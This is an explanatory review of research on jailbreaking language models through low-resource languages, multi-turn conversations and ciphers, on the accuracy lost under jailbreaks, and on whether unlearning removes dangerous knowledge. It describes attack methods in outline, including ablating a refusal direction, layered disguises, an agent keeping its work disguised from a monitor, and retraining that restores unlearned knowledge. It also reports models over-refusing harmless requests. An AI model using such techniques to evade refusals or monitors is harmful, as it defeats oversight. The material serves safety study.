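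They first measured refusals in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. From high-resource to low-resource languages, Qwen's refusal rate fell from 85.6% to 28.8% and Llama's from 83.5% to 32.5%, while Gemma's fell only from 94.5% to 70.3%. Refusals of harmless requests stayed low, at about 10% in the low-resource languages.

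The next step was to find a *harmfulness direction*. As a model reads a request, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Aziz and colleagues took the activations h(x) at the last token of each request x, in one middle layer. They averaged them over harmful requests to get μ_H and over harmless requests to get μ_N. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

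v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

Each request then gets a harmfulness score, which measures how far its activations lie along that direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

They computed v from the ten high-resource languages only. To test whether v affects refusal, they removed it from the activations while the model ran, replacing h with h − (h · v)v. The refusal rate for harmful prompts in high-resource languages dropped to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, which shows that v contributes to refusal.

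They then scored requests in the low-resource languages with the same v. A standard measure of separation is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would be 0.5 if the score were useless. This chance was above 0.85 for most languages, and it stayed high in several cases where the model seldom refused. The models had therefore encoded something about harm even in languages where they seldom refused harmful requests.

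Harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model refuses when the score passes 6. Harmful English requests score about 9 and harmless ones about 2, so the model usually refuses only the harmful ones. If harmful Amharic requests score about 5 and harmless ones about 1, the scores still separate the two groups, but most of the harmful requests score below 6 and the model answers them. As this explanation predicts, adding a multiple of v to the activations brought refusals back, and low-resource languages needed a larger multiple.

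The repair uses the same idea and does not retrain the model:

1. Fit a simple classifier on activations from the high-resource languages, using ten harmfulness directions instead of one.
2. Add 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language and reset the classifier's threshold.
3. When the classifier flags a request as harmful, add v to the activations. Otherwise, remove v.

Across the three models and six low-resource languages, this raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2% and for harmless requests from 9.8% to 12.7%. The 32 examples mattered most for Llama. The repair widened the gap between its two refusal rates from 26.6 points to 41.5 with the examples, but narrowed it to 19.0 without them.

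The models still didn't refuse a third of harmful requests, and the reasons differed by model. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabeled 94% of these requests as harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the model complied even with v added.

The paper's title claims a little more than its experiments support. Aziz and colleagues counted refusals, but a reply that isn't a refusal need not be a harmful answer. In Dahir's Somali test, the same models' non-refusals were mostly unclear. Aziz and colleagues also gave the models a general knowledge exam in four of their low-resource languages. Before the repair, the models scored between 23% and 35%, when guessing among the four options would give 25%. A model probably needs much less Yoruba to recognise that a request is about poison than to answer it usefully. Some of these models may recognise the harm and fail to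 refuse, but be unable to give a useful answer.

Still, the result is good news for developers. If the model represents harm in a language before it can do much else in that language, developers don't need a large body of safety data in it before the model can refuse harmful requests.

### The gap in recent models

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models and collected 81,900 replies, or two per model for each prompt. The models gave unsafe replies to 24.5% of prompts in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap varied widely between models. In the table, a positive number means the model was less safe in low-resource languages.

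| Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

Lee and colleagues write that all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had gaps within 1 point, but they list Google's Gemini 3 Pro at +2.8. The broader claim still holds, since the first three models in the table account for the entire average gap and the other ten average about −0.2.

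The results for the small models also fit the earlier evidence. Llama 3.1 8B, which has the largest gap here, refused 39% of harmful requests in Swahili in Aziz's data, while Gemma 2 9B, which has almost no gap, refused 86%.

Nearly a quarter of replies were unsafe in both groups, so the small gap between them does not mean that the models were safe. That rate is far higher than Deng found for plain prompts in 2023, but the two aren't comparable because the models and the grading differ. The three low-resource languages in MultiJail are also among the larger low-resource languages, and no comparable test covers Hmong or Guarani in these models. Developers may also have trained against MultiJail, which has been public since 2023.

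A model that replies to a Javanese prompt with gibberish counts as safe, so a gap of zero could also conceal poor comprehension. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked into this in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They ran MultiJail on 61 configurations from five model families, collecting 1.9 million replies, and found 22 configurations that were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. Grok models gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Only 2.2% of Grok's safe replies showed signs that the model had not understood the prompt. Correcting for this changed the unsafe rates by less than 1 percentage point, which indicates that Grok could read the languages and refused more often in them.

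The count of 22 overstates how widespread this is, because many configurations are the same model with different sampling settings. The 22 include all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. GPT models often still did worst in Swahili or Javanese, though their overall unsafe rates were only 4% to 7%. Zhang and colleagues also found that replies to the same prompt varied more in low-resource languages, so testing each prompt only once can give misleading results.

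Lee and colleagues suggest that some models are more careful in a language they know less well because they treat an unusual language as a warning sign. In their main experiment, which used 1,235 elaborate attacks on national security topics in English and Korean, harm scores were about 10 points lower in Korean. Part of this difference was an artefact, because the attack writers had refined their attacks against models in English. When Lee and colleagues reduced each attack to a plain request, the five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by an average of 4.5 points. Five open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, complied more often in Korean, by 6 points. So the old gap, with more compliance outside English, can reappear in strong open models that show none on MultiJail.

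This kind of caution is a poor substitute for understanding, because models also refused more of the harmless requests in Korean, in some cases about twice as many. Korean speakers therefore get a worse product, and the extra refusals would probably fade if a developer trained the model to treat Korean as normal.

### Longer conversations and native speakers

A model may refuse a single harmful request in a language but still comply over the course of a conversation. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, in Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu.

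Single translated requests rarely drew harmful responses. Only DeepSeek's rate went above 10%, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Marx and Dunaiski contrast this with a rate of 83.49%, which they attribute to Deng's test of GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili. That figure must come from prompts with an added jailbreak instruction, because ChatGPT averaged only 14.9% on plain prompts across Deng's three low-resource languages. Bengali alone was at 28.3%, which leaves at most 16.5% for Kiswahili, so the rate on plain Kiswahili prompts had much less room to fall than the comparison suggests.

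Conversations over several turns were far more effective, but they were effective in English too.

| Language | Harmful, machine translation | Harmful, native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73% | 88% |
| Afrikaans | 69% | 89% |
| Kiswahili | 62% | 63% |
| isiZulu | 49% | 62% |
| isiXhosa | 46% | 58% |

With machine translation, success rates in all four low-resource languages were lower than in English, which suggests that these languages are no longer a special weakness. But the models gave more gibberish and unrelated replies in isiZulu and isiXhosa, and the languages with worse translations had lower success rates. Some of the apparent safety in those languages therefore came from confusion, and that apparent safety shrank when native speakers wrote the messages.

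The native speakers could also adapt to the model's replies, which the automated test could not, so better wording explains only part of the increase. The samples were also small, at 55 conversations and 47 single requests. The results leave little doubt that these models were vulnerable to long conversations, but they are much weaker evidence that the language made them so.

### Did scale or safety training close the gap?

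Frontier models of 2026 are better at languages than GPT-4 was in 2023, and their developers have had three years to train refusals in more languages. Either change could explain the smaller gap. The companies don't publish enough about their training to settle the question, but experiments on open models help.

Some evidence suggests that larger models are less likely to comply with harmful requests in lower-resource languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) in 12 European languages. In the six lower-resource languages, such as Latvian and Slovenian, harmful requests succeeded 18.5% of the time against the smaller model and 4.4% against the larger one. In the high-resource languages, the rates were similar,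 at 2.0% and 1.6%.

But size does not explain the ranking in the MultiJail replication. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and a gap of 8.8 points, while Gemma 2, with 9 billion, has a gap of less than 1.

To test the effect of training directly, Krasnodębska and colleagues also took versions of the two Llama models from which other developers had removed refusals. They trained these on pairs of replies to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer, using either English pairs only or equal numbers of pairs in each of the 12 languages. For the 70B model, English-only training left an average attack success rate of 9.1% in the lower-resource languages, with Slovenian at 19.8%. Training in all 12 languages lowered the average to 0.8%.

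This result did not hold for the 8B model, where English-only training did slightly better, at 3.3% against 6.0%. The version with all 12 languages also had 12 times as many examples. Quantity can't be the whole explanation for the 70B model, though, because training on six high-resource languages used six times as many examples as English alone and still left the rate at 5.2%. On this evidence, a larger model does not automatically carry English refusals into other languages, and may do so less well than a small one.

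Deng and colleagues had found something similar on a smaller scale in 2023. They used ChatGPT to generate 500 training examples across ten languages, about a third of them harmful requests with safe replies, and then trained ChatGPT on those examples. Its unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. With the added jailbreak instruction, the rate fell only from 81% to 60%. The more safety examples they included, the less useful the model became on ordinary tasks, possibly because most of the safe replies were brief refusals.

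Multilingual safety training can close most of the gap on plain requests. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that such training closed the gap in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The safety gap between languages remains wide outside frontier models. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and found a persistent gap, which they trace to sparse pretraining data, too few safety examples written by native speakers, and refusals that transfer poorly between languages. African languages have especially few safety tests, and translated tests miss local dangers. In one study they cite, an open model replying in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

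Lemofouet and colleagues also cite Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), who found that training a model on a new language can weaken its refusals even when all the training text is harmless. A team that adapts an open model to Somali could therefore raise c and lower r at the same time. It would need to retest refusals in Somali after the training and count unclear replies separately.

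## Are models still confused by disguised requests?

A developer can train and test a model's refusals in Zulu. Disguises are harder to cover, because anyone can invent a cipher in a few minutes and no developer can train a model on a cipher that doesn't exist yet. For some years, this gap mattered less because models couldn't understand many disguised requests.

*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested five models on harmless sentences, including "Wkh vxq ulvhv lq wkh hdvw", which is "The sun rises in the east" in a cipher that many children learn. Suppose someone uses the same cipher to ask which window of a house gets the morning light. A weak model can't decode the question and replies with nonsense. A better model decodes it, but this takes up so much of its capacity that it gets the answer wrong and says "the west window".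 If the question had been harmful, either failure would have protected people.

Researchers call the loss of accuracy that a model suffers when it answers through a jailbreak the *jailbreak tax*. It fits into the earlier formula for harmful answers. Let *c* now be the chance that the model can answer the plain version of a request and *T* the share of that ability that the jailbreak destroys, with *r* still the chance of a refusal. Then

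h = c(1 − T)(1 − r)

T is close to 1 when the model can't decode the request at all, and 0 when the disguise doesn't impair the model's performance, which leaves refusal as the only safeguard.

### How well can models read a disguise?

The early trend was for stronger models to be more vulnerable to disguised requests. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reported more unsafe replies from GPT-4 than from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo when the chat was in cipher. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) also found stronger models more vulnerable, with harmful answers most common when the disguise was neither too hard for the model nor close to plain text.

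The models of 2024 still varied widely in how well they could read encoded text. Maskey and colleagues scored decoding from 0 to 1, averaging exact matches with two measures that give partial credit. On the cipher in the sunrise sentence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 and GPT-4o 0.96, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.19 and Mistral Large 0.07. All five models failed on another classical cipher that the researchers had also rated as easy. That cipher is rare in ordinary text and makes a message almost eight times as long in tokens.

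Models seem able to read disguises that don't occur in their pretraining data, contrary to what Maskey and colleagues concluded. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made up a disguise and supplied the information needed to undo it. Four models, including the small Llama 3.1 8B, decoded between 82% and 98% of the requests.

A model can also give a harmful answer after decoding only part of a request. On a different disguise, Gemini 1.5 Flash recovered the exact request only 8% of the time but gave harmful answers to 66% of requests. Handa and colleagues read some of the replies and found that models often reconstruct part of a sentence and guess the rest. A tester who measures only exact decoding will therefore overestimate how much protection remains.

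Failures to decode can also be refusals. When Maskey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet simply to decode text in the sunrise cipher, it got 99% of the harmless texts exactly right but only 64% of the harmful instructions. The cipher was the same, so the content presumably caused most of the difference. GPT-4o's score fell less, from 90% to 76%, and it decoded 95% of a set of harmful *replies*. A model that declines to decode a harmful sentence has understood it, unlike a model that can't read the cipher.

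Models have since become much better at decoding. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a benchmark on which five frontier models broke 65% to 86% of the cryptographic schemes that have known practical breaks. Breaking a published scheme differs from reading a disguised sentence in a chat, but a developer would be unwise to assume that a puzzle simple enough for a user to set is too hard for these models.

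### Requests at the edge of a model's ability

A model that can read a disguised request may still refuse it. To test this, Handa and colleagues used 50 harmful requests, each with an added sentence meant to nudge the model toward answering. GPT-4o mini then labeled the replies as safe or unsafe. The table shows their results for the invented disguise that all four of their original models could read.

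| Model | Harmful answers, no disguise | Requests decoded | Harmful answers, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 90% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 82% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 92% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% | 40% |

GPT-4o read the disguise best and gave the fewest harmful answers, so this table does not show that models better at reading the disguise are less safe. But the two Llamas answered about half or more of the requests even without a disguise. The disguise had the most effect on the models that normally refused more often, adding 58 points for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o but only 6 for the larger Llama.

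Handa and colleagues then put one disguise on top of another. The weaker models could decode hardly any of these requests, and the second layer didn't make them more vulnerable. GPT-4o could still decode many of them, and its worst result rose from 40% to 78%. With the combination that produced the 78%, it decoded 92% of the requests, nearly as many as with the single disguise, even though the second layer had weakened its refusals considerably.

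This is mismatched generalization at the limit of models' abilities. GPT-4o could read disguised requests that the other three models mostly could not, but it was not yet as good at refusing them as it was at reading them.

A later version of the study added two models that reason in writing before they answer, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b (a small OpenAI model that anyone can download). GPT-5 gave no harmful answers when requests were in any one of the researchers' five proposed disguises, but it did answer 4% of requests in one better-known disguise. With two layers of disguise, GPT-5 answered at most 8%, and Handa and colleagues report a rise from 60% to 72% for gpt-oss-20b.

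The contrast between these two models is more informative than GPT-5's rise from 0% to 8%. Both models decoded most of the doubly disguised requests. GPT-5 decoded 78% of them in the combination where it reached 8%, so failure to decode them explains little of its low rate. The two models differ mainly in r, but some of the gap is an artefact because the grader often marked gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning as unsafe even when the problem wasn't in the answer.

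The 8% is four requests out of 50, in the worst of 12 combinations. In most of the others, GPT-5 answered at most two. The difference between four and none out of 50 has a p-value of about 0.12, which isn't significant by the usual standard even before adjusting for the choice of the worst result. GPT-5 also decoded double disguises about as often as single ones, so they were hardly at the limit of what it could read. Refusals may weaken as requests become more convoluted, but this result can't establish that. It does show that a model can read disguises that worked on its predecessor and still refuse nearly all of the harmful requests in them.

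### Refusing everything in a disguise

A model could also reach 0% by refusing anything that looks odd. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested for this by disguising 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They used four small downloadable models, all of which could read the disguise. The figures are the percentages of requests that each model refused.

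| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

Llama refused disguised requests equally often whether they were harmless or harmful, so its refusals didn't indicate harm. A benchmark with only harmful requests would not show this, and would rank Llama as the safest of the four under disguise. Mistral refused harmful requests far more often in disguise than in plain English, which would be strange if its refusals were based on harm.

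Attackers usually wrap a disguised request in text telling the model that the request is disguised. Zhang and colleagues put undisguised requests in the same wrapper to measure its effect separately. They found that the wrapper accounted for most of the decline in two models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, while in a third model most of the decline came from the altered characters.

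The format of the message triggers a refusal like this, much as a banned word triggers a word list, so the refusal depends on neither ignorance nor understanding. Like the extra refusals in Korean, it would probably fade with ordinary training in that format. Further training did help one model family tell harmful disguised requests from harmless ones. The gap between its refusal rates for the two grew from 20 percentage points to 46. The gap for plain-text requests also grew, from 55 points to 80, so the gap for disguised requests remained about 35 points smaller.

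The effect also varied between disguises. With a second disguise, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, while Qwen refused 86% and 9%. Qwen could evidently classify many of those requests by their content.

GPT-5 seems to have avoided this problem, at least with single disguises. Handa and colleagues rewrote their 50 requests to be harmless while keeping the alarming words, then disguised them. Of the models they compared, GPT-5 was the best at answering these requests properly, which makes it more likely that it refused the harmful versions because it understood them. Zhang and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to frontier models. Their control is still worth running on any model, because without it a developer can't tell whether a low rate of harmful answers comes from refusals based on understanding.

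### The jailbreak tax

The tax is hard to measure with harmful questions, because few people can check the replies and publishing the correct answers could do harm. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore used harmless questions with known answers, mostly in school mathematics and biology. They made models refuse these questions by instructing them to refuse the subject, training them to refuse it, or rewording maths problems to seem harmful. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers.

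Their formula for the tax is

T = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / (accuracy without it)

The second accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect the tax. For example, Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of the school mathematics questions right. The attack that lowered its accuracy most had a tax of 91%, which means the model got only about 8% of the questions it answered right.

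The tax depended heavily on the attack. The highest across all the tests was 92%, but showing the model many examples of compliance or retraining it to answer barely reduced its accuracy. An attack's success rate didn't predict how much accuracy the model lost. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the reworded sums, two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy was 26%.

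Nikolić and colleagues also found that the tax was no lower for Llama 3.1 405B than for the 8B and 70B versions, and no higher for harder mathematics. On this evidence, a developer might have hoped that the tax would persist in stronger models.

### The tax in stronger models

Newer evidence points the other way. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured the tax for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and the rest used methods such as role play. Most of the 28 came from people who had attacked real products, for Anthropic's bug bounty or as professional testers.

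The questions came from five multiple-choice benchmarks in biology and other sciences, and none was harmful in itself. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as requesting an explanation first, and kept the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak. They ran Opus 4.6 with and without extended written reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking.

The table averages their published results over the five benchmarks. "Points lost" is the absolute loss, so a fall from 60% to 45% is 15 points. The relative loss would be 25%, because 15 is a quarter of 60.

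| Model | Accuracy, no jailbreak | Accuracy, jailbroken | Points lost | Mean relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

(The last column is the average of the five relative losses, so it differs slightly from what the other columns would give.)

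The absolute and relative losses both shrink at every step. The relative loss shrinks faster, partly because the stronger models start from a higher score. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 with thinking scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five benchmarks.

Much of the improvement seems to come from better decoding. In transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on one benchmark of graduate-level science, success at decoding correlated with precision on the questions (r = 0.793), which would account for about 63% of the variation. Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that Haiku couldn't. Losses from jailbreaks without ciphers mostly dropped to single digits once models improved on Haiku, while losses from complex ciphers fell more gradually.

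Jailbreaks that added more tokens also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. How unusual the text looked made no significant difference, so the loss seems to come from how much text the model has to process.

### Reasoning suffers more than recall

A model that receives a question in cipher has to answer it as well as read it. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark needed by comparing scores with and without asking the models to reason. Reasoning added about 1 point on a set of biology questions that mostly tests recall, and 25 points on the graduate-level science questions. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by a relative 12.0% on the recall questions and 21.8% on the science questions.

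The stronger models nearly always lost more on the benchmarks that needed more reasoning. Haiku lost 30% or more on every benchmark, which makes sense if it often failed before it could start to reason. Five benchmarks are too few to be sure of the pattern, particularly as they also differ in subject and length. But the pattern agrees with an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhu and colleagues, in which models struggled to reason *in* a cipher even when they could translate it accurately.

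On one benchmark, about planning steps in DNA cloning, thinking raised Opus 4.6's normal score from 75.8% to 97.0% but its jailbroken score only from 62.7% to 73.2%. The share of its score that the model lost when jailbroken grew from 17% to 25%, even though the jailbroken model did better at the task. This benchmark accounts for about two thirds of the loss that remains in the strongest configuration. On the other four benchmarks, the average loss is only 3.5%, or 2.9 points.

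Disguising a request may therefore impair a model's newest reasoning skills the most. That would leave some protection on the hardest tasks the model can do, but only temporarily, and an attacker would still get better answers from each new model.

The tax was much larger in a preliminary test of longer tasks, where a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals worked as a research agent, using tools and handing work to other agents. The agent decoded each disguised task once and then worked in plain text, which an outside monitor could read, so Zhu and colleagues told it to keep its work disguised throughout. Its average score fell from 58.6% to about 35%, a relative loss of 40%, compared with the 8% to 15% the same model lost on the question sets.

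The 40% covers nine jailbreaks with 30 tasks each, and the losses in accuracy ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. With the ciphers, the agent often reverted to plain text, and on average only between 28% and 77% of its turns stayed disguised. A better-designed attack might reduce accuracy less, while one that kept the agent fully disguised might reduce it more. Either way, the loss depends on someone monitoring the agent's work, because otherwise the attacker could let it work in plain text.

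### Does capability explain the smaller tax?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the tax shrinks as models become more capable. The ranking is very regular, but the models also differ in generation and size, and Anthropic may have changed how it trains them to handle odd inputs. The headline comparison of 33.1% with 7.7% is also between a small model without thinking and a large one with it. Without thinking, Opus 4.6 lost 11.4%, practically the same as Opus 4.5, so the last part of the fall came from letting one model think.

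Refusals could also have distorted the figures. Zhu and colleagues divided correct answers by all the questions, so a refusal counted as a wrong answer, whereas Nikolić and colleagues left refusals out. If Haiku refused more of the strange-looking inputs than Opus did, some of its apparent confusion was caution about answering.

Multiple choice makes the losses look smaller than they are. The recall questions have four options, so a model that understood nothing would still score about 25% by guessing. Haiku's score on these questions fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%, but it lost 47% of the part of its score above 25%. For Opus 4.6 with thinking, the same correction raises the loss only from 2% to 3%. In some set-ups the answer options also appeared in plain text, so a model could pick a likely option without decoding the question. Correcting for guessing widens the difference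 between the two models, which supports the trend, but neither model's figure measures how well a jailbroken model would write a long answer unaided.

The conflict with Nikolić's result may be smaller than it seems. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in that study, scored 82.8% on biosecurity questions from the same collection as Zhu's recall questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in Zhu's study, scored 82.2%. If the scores are comparable, Nikolić's most capable models were only about as capable as Zhu's weakest, and the tax may start to fall only above that level.

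The two studies also used different attacks. In some of the attacks that degraded answers most in the earlier study, another model rewrote the request, which can remove details needed to answer it. A more capable model can decode a cipher but still can't recover a number that the rewrite left out. This explanation is a guess, since neither team tested it.

Even if capability explains the whole trend, the tax is only one factor in h. Zhu and colleagues asked harmless questions, which measured what the models could still do but not what they would agree to do. Most of their jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, though Opus 4.6 with thinking lost just 2% of its accuracy under the automated attack that got past them most reliably. The researchers advise developers not to count on a meaningful tax.

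In the table, jailbroken accuracy rises from 40.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 76.5% for Opus 4.6 with thinking. If both models let through the same share of harmful requests, Opus would give nearly twice as many correct answers. To offset this, the share that gets through would have to fall by almost half. In tests by Handa and colleagues, the worst result for doubly disguised requests fell by about nine tenths between GPT-4o and GPT-5, so an improvement of that size is possible. But those tests used another company's models and a different set of attacks, and neither study measured whether Claude's refusals improved as much.

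## Does unlearning remove knowledge or only hide it?

A model can decode a disguised request and still be harmless if it lacks the knowledge to answer it. Developers try to achieve this with *unlearning*, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. In the formula h = c(1 − r), refusal training raises r, but attackers keep finding inputs that lower it again. Unlearning aims to lower c instead. If it succeeds, even a jailbroken model can't provide the dangerous information.

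A developer could be sure of this result by deleting the material from the training data and training a new model from scratch, but that costs too much to repeat for every deletion. Developers instead adjust the finished model using two collections of text. One covers the *forget domain*, the knowledge they want to remove, such as research on making viruses more dangerous. The other covers the *retain domain*, the knowledge they want to keep, such as ordinary biology.

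### Gradient ascent and RMU

Training adjusts a model's parameters, also called its weights, to make the training text more likely. *Gradient ascent* does the reverse for the forget domain. It minimises

L_forget = mean of log π(x) over forget texts x

where π(x) is the probability that the model gives to the text x. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the method keeps pushing long after the text has become very unlikely, and the damage spreads. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, tried it on a model that had memorised news articles. The score for knowledge the model should forget fell from 66 to 0, but so did the score for knowledge it should keep, from 55 to 0.

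The usual remedy is to add a second term to the loss, giving L = L_forget + α·L_retain, where L_retain is the ordinary training loss on retain texts and α sets its weight. On the same test, this version scored 25 on the forget domain and 34 on the retain domain. Another remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), multiplies the gradient that lowers a forget text's probability by 2/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the text's current log-probability minus its original value and β is a constant. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 as the text becomes less likely.

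*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) targets the model's activations instead of its output probabilities. It takes one layer and a random direction u, and minimises

L = mean of ‖h(t) − k·u‖² over forget tokens + α · mean of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain tokens

Here h(t) is the layer's activation for token t, h₀(t) is the activation in the original model, and k is a fixed scale. The first term pushes every activation on forget text toward the same meaningless vector, so the later layers receive no useful information. The second term keeps the other activations close to their original values.

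*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU, along with 4,157 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. An early version of RMU pushed activations toward a computed "novice" direction instead of a random one. It lowered the biology score of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3%, and that of Yi, with 34 billion, from 76.3% to 30.9%. Guessing would score 25%. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by only 1.5 points for Zephyr and 3.9 for Yi, but scores in virology and computer security, which are closely related to the knowledge being removed, dropped sharply.

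Li and colleagues had reason to think the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations did barely better than guessing. An automated attack got an answer from the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps.

### Shallow unlearning

After unlearning, a model can score poorly on questions about the targeted material either because the knowledge is gone or because it is still in the model's weights but the questions no longer elicit it. The low score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

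In *SoK*, a review of 187 works, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) object that most evaluations test only what a model can recall in its current state, not what it could recall if its weights were slightly different. Unlearning is *shallow* if the knowledge seems to be gone but a small change to the weights brings it back. A model's *tamper resistance* is the amount of further training needed to restore the knowledge.

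If a tester retrains an unlearned model on the forgotten facts and it then recites them, it may have just learned them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that can't be guessed from them. For example, knowing when a treaty was signed doesn't reveal the year the World Health Organization was founded.

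They made a model forget all the facts in such a set, then split the set at random into T and V. They retrained the model on T and tested it on V. Nothing in T could teach the model the facts in V, so any that came back must have been in the weights all along. Their measure is

Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

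The original model gets the same retraining, so the ratio doesn't credit the unlearned model for merely getting used to the question format.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The facts came from dates of twentieth-century events, a general knowledge exam, and a version of the WMDP questions without overlapping items. They tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. For knowledge the model learned in pretraining, every recovery rate was above 88%.

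Guessing inflates the recovery rate, as it did the scores of jailbroken models. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, a model that has lost all the tested knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% therefore means that about 80% of the knowledge came back.

Even when the researchers strengthened RMU until the model's retain score fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates. This suggests that the need to preserve the retain domain doesn't explain why these methods fail to remove knowledge.

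Knowledge that the model had learned in fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, was harder to recover after two of the three unlearning methods. The researchers taught the model invented birthdays and then used each method to remove them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for the other two, not far above guessing. Fine-tuned facts may be less deeply embedded and therefore easier to remove. Many unlearning benchmarks use such facts because they are convenient, so their results probably overstate how well the methods work.

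A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the knowledge was gone, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, where retraining on T wouldn't reach it. Deeb and Roger checked for this by building a model that hid some birthdays, which were certain to be in its weights, while still giving others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test can detect at least some knowledge hidden fact by fact.

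### Unrelated text also brings the knowledge back

Restoring the knowledge doesn't require training on any of the forgotten facts. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024), RMU lowered a Llama 3 8B model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 71.0% to 10.8%, and further training on ordinary web pages raised it to 72.0%. Scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because a reply that doesn't answer counts as wrong. The training ran for 1,000 steps, but in most of the paper's tests 100 were enough for a full recovery.

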